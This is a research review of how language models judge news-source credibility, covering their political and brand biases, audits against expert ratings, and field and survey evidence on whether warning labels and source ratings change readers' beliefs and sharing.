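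Repeating the same text affected the models' answers much more than adding a second source that supported the claim. If models treat real web pages the same way, a false report that many sites copy could outweigh an official record. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect, but repetition still often reversed their ranking of sources. Retraining one small model and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect by up to 79 percent. The models also rarely declined to answer, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. When the tables had no source names, eight of the 13 models gave "Can't be answered" a probability below 10 percent.

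For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues asked 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, to choose between articles from real outlets. For each of 3,855 news events from AllSides, the models had one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. Hiding the outlets' names changed the choices substantially. When the researchers swapped the names but left the articles unchanged, the larger models' choices tended to follow the names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Choosing an article is not the same as judging it true, but if a model can see who published an article, its grade may also largely repeat the outlet's reputation. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports similar built-in expectations about eight news brands in models that process images as well as text.

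Newer models still favour some sources over others, at least outside news. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that searched for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The researchers compared pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where a model selected only one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the models typically chose the worse one 68 percent of the time. When the sites were reversed, they did so 2 percent of the time. Supplying details missing from a listing reduced the preference, so part of it comes from using the source to fill gaps. Models may do the same with short news items that give few details.

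### What search and curated evidence add

A model that checked the claims themselves would have much less need for a source's reputation. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to assign PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", to more than 6,000 claims. They scored the models by average F1 across the six labels.

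Standard models answering from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Versions that reason at length before answering were not consistently better. Those that improved gained 0.06 on average, and one Gemini model's score fell by 0.03. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page. Curated evidence helped every model. The researchers built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, and software added to each prompt the summaries closest to the claim. With nine summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

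The curated evidence usually included PolitiFact's verdict on the claim being checked. Each summary ended with a verdict, and the article about that claim was among the top six summaries 98 percent of the time. The model mostly had to find the matching summary and repeat its verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation of models is access to the right information, not reasoning about it. Their test can't establish that, because it supplied the verdicts along with the evidence. Removing the verdicts would show how well the models can judge claims from the evidence alone.

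Web search had a similar advantage, since GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 percent of its answers. Both methods are useful for old claims that keep circulating, but fact-checkers won't yet have published a verdict on a claim that appeared this morning.

Newer chatbots answer questions about emerging news fairly well. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports 88 percent accuracy over 12,600 answers. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in seven. These were factual questions with known answers, which are easier to answer than a disputed claim is to grade.

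*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports an August 2026 test that comes closer to grading. It compared verdicts from GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, with PolitiFact's on 2,159 claims. The test merged the verdicts into true and false, so its results can't be compared with DeVerna's six-label scores. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 91 percent of the false or mostly false claims but only 66 percent of the true or mostly true ones. The older models in Loru's study also caught most unreliable sites but rejected many reliable ones.

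That imbalance matters a lot where most items are true. In a feed of 95 true claims and 5 false ones, GPT-5.4's error rates would produce about 37 warnings, of which only 4 or 5 would be correct. PolitiFact chooses contentious claims, so the false alarm rate for ordinary news is probably lower. Even at 10 percent, about two-thirds of the warnings would be wrong.

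## Scorer bias and what audits have measured

A scorer's mistakes are more serious if they fall mostly on one kind of publisher. Scorer bias is systematic error that favours one kind of source over another of equal quality. To measure it, we subtract each outlet's true quality from its grade, average these errors within each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's. The result equals the gap in average grades minus the gap in average quality. For example, if left-leaning outlets in some country have an average true quality of 70 out of 100 and right-leaning ones 60, an unbiased scorer's average grades would also differ by 10 points.

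| | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | Gap in grades | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True quality | 70 | 60 | | |
| Scorer A | 70 | 60 | 10 | None |
| Scorer B | 65 | 65 | 0 | 10 points towards the right |
| Scorer C | 75 | 55 | 20 | 10 points towards the left |

Scorer A is unbiased, even though its average scores for the two sides differ by 10 points. Scorer B underrates one side by 5 points and overrates the other by 5, so both sides get the same average and it looks the fairest. The same would be true if the sides were swapped.

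Nobody has a list of true quality scores, so auditors compare AI scorers' ratings with those of human experts. That comparison only measures how far a model leans relative to the experts. A model that leans 3 points to the left of the experts is biased 7 points to the left if the experts themselves lean 4 points left, and unbiased if they lean 3 points right.

### Nine models and 7,523 websites

Later audits often build on *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023), which was updated in February 2025 to cover models from 2024. Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they had no information about it. The reference ratings were scores that Lin and colleagues had combined from six sets of expert ratings.

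The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order, was 0.79 between models and 0.50 between models and experts. Individual models' correlations with the experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.55. GPT-3.5, an older model tested for comparison, also scored 0.50, and larger models were not consistently more accurate. A correlation of 0.50 is low, though above the weakest agreement between two of the expert sets. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they summarise similar descriptions of the outlets in overlapping training data, which would limit the benefit of combining several models.

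These correlations come from the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, 41 percent of the total. Each company's larger models refused more often than its smaller ones, mainly on obscure sites. Refusing is the correct response when a model has no information about a site. Among the sites that a model did rate, its agreement with the experts had no clear connection to the site's popularity, perhaps because the model had refused to rate the sites it had the least information about.

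Smaller models were more likely to guess. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that some models confused one organisation with another or rated sites they had failed to identify. The address aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. Five of the nine models took it for the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org, and gave it scores from 0.8 to 1. OpenAI's o1-mini attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and gave it 0.7. The other three said they had no information. A reader who consulted several of these models would probably have found that they agreed about the site, even though none of them had identified it.

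### The lean to the left

To test for political bias, Yang and Menczer used 2,683 sites for which other researchers had measured the audience's politics. Those researchers had matched more than half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and scored each site from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). Yang and Menczer called sites below zero left-leaning and sites above zero right-leaning. They subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating for each site, then compared the average differences for the two groups. This is the calculation defined above, with expert ratings in place of true quality.

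With no political instructions, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites by a statistically significant margin, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini. Experts also rated left-leaning sites higher in quality on average, but that can't explain the result by itself, because the calculation subtracts the expert ratings.

The size of the lean is less clear because Yang and Menczer mostly report t-statistics, which show how confidently one can rule out chance but not the lean's size in points. If a model rated all 2,683 sites, half on each side, and its differences from the experts had a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of only 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale would be statistically significant but would hardly change any outlet's grade.

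The subtraction also assumes that models and experts use the scale in the same way. Suppose the experts' averages are 0.8 for left-leaning sites and 0.6 for right-leaning ones. A model that ranks every site as the experts do, but keeps its scores closer to the middle, might average 0.75 and 0.65. The calculation would then show a lean of 0.1 to the right. Experts did rate left-leaning sites higher in this data, so model scores closer to the middle than the experts' would have hidden a left lean, while more extreme scores could have created a false one.

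Yang and Menczer also told the models to identify as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. All the models favoured right-leaning sites as Republicans, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites as Democrats. As Independents, five showed no significant lean and four still leaned left, though less than they did as Democrats. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might therefore give two users different trust grades for the same outlet.

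For most models, the average of the Democratic and Republican ratings was closer to the experts' ratings than either set alone. Instructing a model to rate as an Independent worked about as well as averaging the ratings from all three roles. Each method was best for four models, and the differences between them were marginal. Even the least biased versions agreed only moderately with the experts, so political lean explains only part of the disagreement.

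### Evidence from newer models

These nine models are now old, and there is little evidence on their successors. In July 2026, Eldifrawi and colleagues were still citing Yang and Menczer for both the models' moderate agreement with experts and their left lean. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It tested three open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025 on 27 US and 20 German outlets, and compared them with Media Bias/Fact Check and with surveys of the public, broken down by political camp.

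The models' ratings matched the experts' much more closely this time, with rank correlations against Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings of 0.80 to 0.84 for US outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for German ones. This may be due to the study's design rather than progress in AI, since all 47 outlets were well known enough to feature in opinion surveys and the researchers averaged each model's answers over many prompts. The models may also have reproduced expert ratings from their training data. AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check appeared in 1.8 percent of the explanations from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and occasionally in those from Llama 3.3, and Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that both models had seen the ratings in training. A model can also use a rating without citing it, so the share of explanations that name a rater is a poor measure of how often grades came from memorized ratings.

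The surveys show how much the experts disagree with part of the public. The table gives rank correlations between ratings of the US outlets' credibility.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |

Republicans tended to trust the outlets that the experts rated low, but the correlation of −0.47 across 27 outlets fell just short of the researchers' strict significance threshold. In Germany, how closely people agreed with the experts depended more on their attitude to the mainstream media than on their politics. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.86 with those of people who agree with mainstream media and at −0.08 with those of people who reject it, compared with 0.83 for the liberal left and 0.40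 for the conservative right.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning because they follow the experts, whose views of US outlets are closer to those of Democrats. That would explain why a model's raw grades are also closer to Democrats' views. It can't explain the lean that Yang and Menczer found, which remained after they subtracted the expert ratings. But all three newer models agreed with Democrats less than the experts did, so this small sample shows no sign of an additional lean.

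When other models do the auditing, the choice of model can also affect the results. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used a panel of language models to judge the political neutrality of encyclopedia articles and found material differences between judges. Nobody had yet checked the panel's ratings against human ones.

### Famous outlets and neglected countries

A scorer can favour outlets because they are well known, although political lean gets most of the attention. All 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested tended to side with newspapers with larger circulations. The newspapers were fictional, so the models had little other information about them, and circulation may be a fair clue to quality. The preference becomes scorer bias if a small newspaper gets a lower grade despite evidence that it is just as accurate.

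Even a famous publisher can lose its advantage if the model doesn't recognise it. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when they used the outlet's name, but in only 53 percent when they used its X handle. This could help impostors whose handles look more like a trusted publisher's name than its real handle does.

Audits reveal very little about obscure outlets, because experts haven't rated most of them. When Aral and colleagues matched search results to Media Bias/Fact Check's database, they found ratings for 20.8 percent of traditional results and 18.7 percent of the references in Google's AI Overviews. Some of the unmatched pages aren't news, but a comparison with these ratings can't detect bias among the roughly four-fifths of AI Overview references that have no rating.

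The gap is wider outside the United States and Europe. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam (2025) repeated Yang and Menczer's test on the country's 20 most popular outlets. As in the original test, the models agreed more with each other (average correlation 0.72) than with local respondents (0.45). They also report that six of nine models favoured outlets aligned with the Awami League, which governed until August 2024, over outlets aligned with the rival Bangladesh Nationalist Party.

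The finding about parties rests on a weak baseline. The reference ratings came from 32 people, mostly young and with a background in journalism or media studies. By majority vote, they labelled 19 of the 20 outlets independent and one, Prothom Alo, as aligned with the Awami League. They labelled none as aligned with the other party, so the comparison depended on party labels that the models themselves had assigned, and those labels often differed from the respondents'. Two outlets have an average credibility score of exactly 1.0, which suggests that few people rated them. The study provides stronger evidence that models and local readers disagree about Bangladeshi outlets than that the models favour a party.

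Its prompts were also in English. A fairer test would use Bangla and include smaller outlets, since this list covers only the publications that a model is most likely to know. In the German study, the language of the prompt made little difference to accuracy, except that GPT-OSS matched the experts' factual ratings slightly better when prompted in English.

### Changing the name and keeping the text

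Researchers can avoid the problem of reference ratings by giving a model the same text attributed to different sources, which holds the quality of the text constant. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. All four models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition the statement had no named source. In the others, the prompt attributed it to a particular AI model, to an unspecified model or person, or to a person from China, France or the United States.

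When no source was given, average agreement was above 90 percent for every combination of writer and rater. It fell when the supposed author was "a person from China", most of all with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's agreement dropped by about 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. On the same political topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by 3. Mistral's drop of 5 points was not statistically significant.

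In one example, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the author was described as "a person" and 0 percent when the author was described as "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The model had graded whether the statement suited its supposed author instead of what it said. The effect depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors than with the same statements given no source, and slightly less when they were attributed to Americans.

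Germani and Spitale measured agreement with opinions rather than trust in news reports, and a model's political leanings can affect its response to a short statement on a contested topic more than its response to a report with named sources. But an author's nationality is not evidence of an argument's quality, so the drop in agreement is clearly bias. This bias did not appear in the tests without a named source, where the models looked almost unanimous.

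*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to news. It examined which articles language models cite, using news from 2024 that AllSides had labelled as left- or right-leaning. The models cited left-leaning outlets notably more often than conventional search methods did. Controlled experiments showed that the models preferred outlets with a left-leaning identity, rather than left-leaning content. They could almost always identify an outlet's politics from its name, but struggled to identify an article's from its text. If AI scorers work the same way, hiding the publisher's name should remove much of their political lean.

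In tests by Khan and colleagues, the larger models' choices tended to follow outlet names, and these models largely agreed on which outlets they preferred. Accounting for these preferences substantially changed the conclusions about the models' politics.

These experiments also cast doubt on audits that only ask a model for a rating. Khan and colleagues found that a model's stated preferences can differ widely from those it shows when choosing between articles. When Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models which of two sources was more credible, the answer contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. In another 139, the stated preference matched the behaviour in direction but was significantly stronger. An audit like Yang and Menczer's may therefore exaggerate how much a model's preference for some outlets affects its answers, and can sometimes get the direction wrong.

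### The dispute over the baseline

Conservative critics argue that the expert ratings themselves lean left. If they are right, the models' bias is larger than Yang and Menczer measured, because the experts' lean adds to it. Most of the criticism concerns NewsGuard. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, compared NewsGuard's ratings of liberal and right-leaning outlets. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, reports that the liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average.

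That 25-point difference is large, slightly more than a site loses for failing NewsGuard's most heavily weighted criterion, which covers false content. But like the 10- and 20-point gaps for Scorers A and C in the table above, it is a difference in scores and doesn't by itself measure bias. All 25 points would be bias if the two groups were equally reliable, and none would be if the liberal outlets deserved the higher scores. The analysis had no separate measure of reliability, so its results are consistent with either case.

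In June 2026 the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, made a more specific complaint. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, points out that NewsGuard rates China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax, a conservative US outlet. The gap may reflect a problem with the scale rather than a preference for the left. As in the earlier example of a state broadcaster, a state newspaper can earn points for reporting accurately on most subjects even if its coverage of a few is misleading.

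Sibarium also notes that NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI companies since February 2023 and suggested using them to train chatbots. A company that trained its chatbot on the ratings would pass on any bias in them. An audit that used NewsGuard as the reference would then find close agreement and little bias.

NewsGuard rejects the charge of bias. Its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), which opposes a US Federal Trade Commission demand for documents, lists right-leaning outlets that score higher than comparable left-leaning ones: Fox News above MSNBC, the Washington Examiner above the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller above the Daily Kos. Newsmax scores well below other conservative outlets, including Fox News and National Review. NewsGuard adds that it has critics on the left, among them Consortium News, whose defamation suit a federal court dismissed in 2025.

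The examples disprove the claim that NewsGuard marks down every conservative outlet, but they don't rule out a bias on average. Suppose scores on each side follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the left-leaning average is 25 points higher. A randomly chosen right-leaning outlet would still outscore a randomly chosen left-leaning one 24 percent of the time, so finding three such pairs would be easy. The comparison between Newsmax and Fox News is more useful because it shows that NewsGuard distinguishes between outlets on the same side. Criticism from both sides is weak evidence of fairness, since any publisher with a low score has a reason to complain, and even a scorer that wrongly failed 40 outlets on the right and 4 on the left would receive complaints from both.

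### Telling bias from real differences

Testing for political bias would take much less work than checking every outlet's grade. If 5 percent of articles from left-leaning outlets and 10 percent from right-leaning ones contained a serious error, about 430 random articles from each side would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would actually need somewhat more, because articles from the same outlet tend to resemble one another. Fact-checkers from both parties could examine the articles with the publishers' names removed.

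The researchers would then have to work out how many points to deduct for each error. They could measure how steeply grades fall as error rates rise among left-leaning outlets, then check whether right-leaning outlets with the same error rates get the same grades. If the right-leaning outlets score 15 points lower, that is strong evidence of bias. Critics could still object that the press's worst failings are the stories it ignores, which a check of published articles would miss.

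NewsGuard's criteria allow an easier test for scorer bias. A quarter of the points are for disclosures that anyone can verify on an outlet's website, whereas the 40 points for avoiding false content and reporting responsibly require more judgement. If right-leaning outlets trail by as large a share of the available points on disclosure as on the other criteria, at least part of the gap reflects real differences in procedure. A gap confined to the 40 points that need judgement would be stronger evidence of bias, though it could also mean that the outlets differ in accuracy but not in disclosure.

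Scorers can also be compared with politically balanced groups of readers. In the balanced ratings that Pennycook and Rand collected, Republicans, like the experts, rated fake and hyperpartisan sites low, which makes it hard to argue that the experts' low ratings merely reflect liberal prejudice. Balanced ratings are less useful for mainstream outlets. Republicans and experts disagreed sharply about the 27 well-known US outlets in the 2026 study, and a balanced average would fall between their ratings without showing who was right.

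The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends testing an AI scorer by asking it to evaluate a text twice, with and without its source, and comparing the answers. Some difference can be justified, because an outlet's record is legitimate evidence about things the text can't show, such as whether a quotation is real. If 95 percent of one outlet's stories are accurate and 90 percent of another's are, swapping their names could reasonably change an article's estimated chance of being true by about 5 points. A 30-point change would mean the model is giving the name more weight than the record supports.

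## What warning labels and source ratings do to belief, sharing and reading

Even an accurate and unbiased trust grade achieves nothing unless readers notice it and act on it. Researchers have studied claim warnings, which mark a particular headline or statement as false, and source ratings, which describe the publisher and leave readers to decide what that means for a given article. To measure the effects, survey experiments ask people how accurate a headline seems or whether they would share it, while field studies record what people click, read or post in ordinary life. The most encouraging results come from survey experiments on claim warnings, but most AI scorers grade outlets or articles, and people will come across those grades while browsing.

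### Warnings on single claims

*Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviewed the research and concluded that warnings generally reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. The size of the effect depends on the label's design and the content it appears on.

One worry is that warnings work only on people who already trust fact-checkers, and so fail with the people most likely to see and share misinformation. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that US conservatives are more likely than others to see and share misinformation, and less likely to trust fact-checking.

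*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 US participants. Ten of the experiments measured belief and eleven measured willingness to share, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Each participant judged 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. A randomly chosen group saw warnings like Facebook's on most of the false headlines, and the control group saw none.

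| Reduction caused by the warning | All participants | Those who most distrusted fact-checkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in false headlines | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Willingness to share them | 24.7% | 16.7% |

These are relative reductions. If 40 percent of people believed a false headline without a warning, a 27.6 percent reduction would leave 29 percent believing it, and a 12.9 percent reduction would leave 35 percent. The warnings had about half the usual effect on belief among the most distrustful, but they did not backfire. The gap in sharing is less certain, because Martel (2023) found no evidence that the effect on sharing depended on trust in an earlier version of the analysis from a master's thesis.

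Martel and Rand suggest several possible reasons why people follow warnings from fact-checkers they say they distrust, which have different implications for AI scorers. The warning may prompt people to take a second look at the headline, in which case a warning from an AI could work just as well. Or people may respect fact-checkers' skill while objecting to their choice of targets, in which case people would need to develop similar respect for an AI scorer. Some Republicans may also express distrust mainly because their party's leaders do. The experiments did not establish which explanation is right.

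Warnings on individual claims also affect behaviour outside surveys. On X, users can propose correction notes for posts, and a note becomes public only if its score passes a threshold. The University of Rochester describes a study of 264,600 posts that compared notes just above the threshold with notes just below it. Users were 32 percent more likely to delete their post if its note was public. Posts on either side of the threshold are probably similar in other ways, so this is good evidence that public notes affect the people who post, but it doesn't show how many readers changed their minds.

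Meta's own figures are weaker evidence. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites company reports that at least 53 percent of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share misinformation decided not to when they saw a fact-checker's warning. There was no control group, so the figure includes people who would have decided not to share if any extra click had been required.

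### Source ratings in surveys

In *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (2023), Celadin, Capraro and colleagues showed 12 true and 12 false headlines to 1,627 Americans. Two groups saw a rating of the publisher, from one to five stars, on half of the headlines. Eight professional fact-checkers supplied the ratings for one group, and 970 lay people supplied them for the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fact-checkers' ratings lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.084, and the lay people's ratings by 0.042. Neither set of ratings measurably affected willingness to share true headlines that carried stars.

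This result probably makes source ratings look more effective than they are. All the false headlines came from sites known for fabricating or grossly distorting news, and all the true ones came from highly reliable outlets, so the stars separated true headlines from false ones about as well as a claim warning would have. In practice, low-rated outlets also publish true stories, and the stars would discourage people from sharing those too.

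*Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* (Prike, Butler and Ecker, 2024) also reported positive results, in a study of 415 people using a simulated social media feed. Every account had a credibility score, including the participant's own. The participant's score rose or fell depending on how they engaged with true and false posts. Participants became better at telling true claims from false ones, and they liked and shared fewer false posts. But they had their own scores to protect, unlike people who read the news with NewsGuard switched on.

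Source labels can fail to change belief, even in a survey. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* reports an experiment from May 2022 in which 2,555 US participants rated the accuracy of tweets from state media outlets on a four-point scale. Some saw the tag that Twitter used at the time, a line of small grey text identifying the account as state-affiliated media. Others saw a fact-check label, which was larger, blue and directly below the tweet. False tweets received an average rating of 1.92 without a label, 1.96 with a state media tag and 1.73 with a fact-check label.

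Most people apparently didn't notice the state media tag. Depending on its wording, between 15 and 31 percent of those who were shown one recalled it correctly, compared with 52 percent for the fact-check label. Among people who were shown no label, 11 percent reported a state media tag. All participants had passed two attention checks, so they were probably paying more attention than ordinary Twitter users do.

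The tag's meaning may also have been a problem, since a third of participants said they had at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media. The two labels differed in size and position as well as in what they told people, so the experiment can't show whether the problem was source information in general or Twitter's small type. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* tested Facebook's version and supports the second explanation, since that label reduced engagement, but only when users noticed it.

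### The NewsGuard field experiment

In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested NewsGuard's commercial source ratings in people's own browsers. In 2020, NewsGuard's extension still marked links with a green shield for outlets that scored at least 60 out of 100 and a red one for those below. Clicking a shield opened a more detailed explanation.

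The survey company YouGov recruited a sample that resembled the US adult population. The researchers first asked everyone whether they were willing to install a browser extension, then offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard's. Both surveys were completed by 3,337 people, 968 of whom also shared records of their browsing. The treatment lasted three to four weeks, until NewsGuard began charging for the extension on 1 July and the free shields stopped showing whether a source was reliable. The researchers continued to record browsing until 13 July.

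Aslett and colleagues measured news diets by the average NewsGuard score of the sites people visited, and by the number and share of visits to reliable and to unreliable sites. None of these five measures changed detectably. Every estimated effect was below 0.08 standard deviations, and even 0.2 is conventionally considered small. They conclude that they can rule out average effects of about 0.09 standard deviations on news diets and 0.07 on survey answers.

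The labels didn't improve beliefs either. In the second survey, participants judged ten widely circulated statements about the Black Lives Matter movement and covid. Six were false, including one that 5G technology spreads covid. Belief in the true and false statements differed between the groups by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Trust in the media, political cynicism and hostility towards the other party didn't change measurably.

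In the second survey, 94 percent of people who had installed the extension felt neutral or positive about it, and 41 percent liked it at least a little. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a rating tool changes what people read.

#### How much the null result rules out

Most participants had little room to improve. Their news diets averaged 87.6 out of 100 before the experiment, and more than 65 percent of them had not visited a single unreliable site in the preceding two to three weeks. Fewer than 12 percent had news diets in which unreliable sites made up at least 5 percent, and only 1.5 percent, about 15 people, had an average score below 60. This is probably typical of the US public, so the result is a fair estimate of the labels' effect on the population as a whole, but a poor test of their effect on people who read unreliable sites every day.

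The researchers compared everyone they had encouraged to install the extension with everyone they had not. This keeps the groups comparable but dilutes any effect, because some of those encouraged didn't install it. The published installation figures conflict. In one passage, 95 percent of the treatment group passed a first check and 80 percent passed both checks. In another, installation was 57 percent among those who completed the second survey. Even with the lower figure, an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations across the whole group would correspond to only 0.16 among those who installed the extension, so non-compliance can't be masking a large average effect.

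A more serious limit is that nobody knows how many shields people saw, because the researchers recorded the pages participants visited but not the links they scrolled past. The median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. The extension worked only on desktop and laptop computers, so people saw no shields on their phones.

The belief test was also indirect, because participants may have heard the false statements from friends or on television, where no shield appeared. In the experiment, three to four weeks with the extension didn't leave people better informed about these topics, but this doesn't show whether a red shield makes readers doubt the article beside it.

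#### The heaviest consumers of unreliable news

The results were more encouraging for the tenth of participants with the worst news diets. Their average reliability score rose 5.4 percent above its pre-experiment level during the treatment, and was 8.6 percent above that level in the two weeks afterwards. If their average had started at 70, it would have risen to about 74 and then 76. People with unusually bad scores tend to drift back towards the average anyway, but that would have happened in the control group too, so it can't explain the difference between the groups.

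The evidence is still thin. A tenth of the browsing sample is only about 97 people, split between the treatment and control groups. The researchers had not planned this analysis and ran it after the main tests found nothing. The effect was also larger after the shields had stopped working. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people had gradually learned which sites to avoid, but in a group this small the increase could easily be chance. They found no significant effect on the news diets of older people, Republicans or people with low digital literacy, groups that tend to read more unreliable news.

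Nieman Lab's *Do browser extensions keep anyone away from fake news sites?* (2022) reports that the researchers wanted to follow up with a sample of heavy consumers. That would be the right test if it also checked beliefs, because the original study did not examine whether this group came to believe fewer false claims.

### Other evidence from live platforms

Some field data on source labels is more positive. *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* examined 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts, before and after Twitter labelled them as state-affiliated. Sharing fell immediately and stayed lower, especially for political content. But the study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups of users, so it can't fully separate the label's effect from other changes at the time, such as how often Twitter recommended those accounts.

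*It's the algorithm* reports a larger randomised test on the search engine DuckDuckGo in early 2023. The test covered 463,024 results pages for searches related to Russia and Ukraine, each with a link to at least one of eleven Russian state-affiliated sites. Some pages carried an information panel quoting Wikipedia on the invasion or on censorship in Russia. On others, DuckDuckGo moved the Russian sites down the list.

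| What DuckDuckGo did | Effect on clicks to the Russian sites |
| --- | --- |
| Added an information panel | No significant reduction |
| Moved the sites down by about six places | Down nearly 30 percent |
| Moved the sites down by about eight places | Down about 50 percent, from 5.84 to 2.90 percent of pages |

The panels were weaker than a source rating, because they sat above or beside the results and didn't mark individual links. The demotion, by contrast, halved clicks without telling readers anything about the sites. DuckDuckGo's ranking policy relies on independent organisations that assess journalistic standards, so the demotion was in effect a hidden use of trust grades.

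Newer research still relies heavily on surveys and prototypes. One reason, according to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), is that outside researchers can post, send messages or buy advertisements on a closed platform, but can't control how it distributes or displays content. *Verify as You Go* (2026) presents a browser extension that uses a language model to detect fake news. Its comparison with earlier extensions lists user-experience tests, including one with 16 participants. But the NewsGuard experiment showed that users can be content with an extension that doesn't change their reading.

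Much of the recent work on "AI labels" concerns labels that identify content as AI-generated, rather than trust grades issued by an AI. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, two survey experiments found that such labels lowered belief in a post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, but lowered willingness to share by only 0.15 and 0.11. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found limited effects beyond perceived accuracy.

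### Why surveys and field studies differ

The kind of label matters as well as the setting, so it is too simple to conclude that labels work in surveys and fail in real life.

| | Claim warning | Source rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Belief and sharing fall by about a quarter (Martel and Rand) | Stars reduce sharing of false headlines (Celadin and colleagues), but small grey tags don't affect belief (*State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*) |
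| Real behaviour | Authors delete more posts (University of Rochester) | No detectable average change in reading (Aslett and colleagues), but less sharing of Chinese state media (*The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing*) |

Attention explains part of the gap. Survey participants see a labelled headline and answer questions about it straight away, whereas people browsing the web may rarely meet an unreliable link and may not notice the label when they do. Suppose 3 of every 100 news pages someone reads come from unreliable sites. With the extension installed, they notice half of the red shields and skip a quarter of the pages where they notice one. Their share of unreliable news falls from 3 percent to about 2.6 percent.

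When readers notice the label in this example, it works about as well as the warnings in Martel and Rand's surveys. But if the share of unreliable news had a standard deviation of 6 points across participants, Aslett and colleagues could reliably have detected only changes of about 0.5 points or more, so they would probably have missed the change in this example. Their result and the survey results can therefore both be right.

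A source rating also gives readers less reason than a claim warning to change their minds about a story. If a fact-checker has shown that a story is false, readers should stop believing it, but a low rating for the outlet leaves open whether the story is false. Even fully attentive readers should therefore react less to a source rating.

Habit matters too, especially for reading. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* reports that visits to unreliable sites from search engines are driven by people looking for those sites. They have already chosen the site when they see NewsGuard's rating, a red shield beside the link. The DuckDuckGo experiment excluded searches for specific websites, which may be one reason demotion worked so well there.

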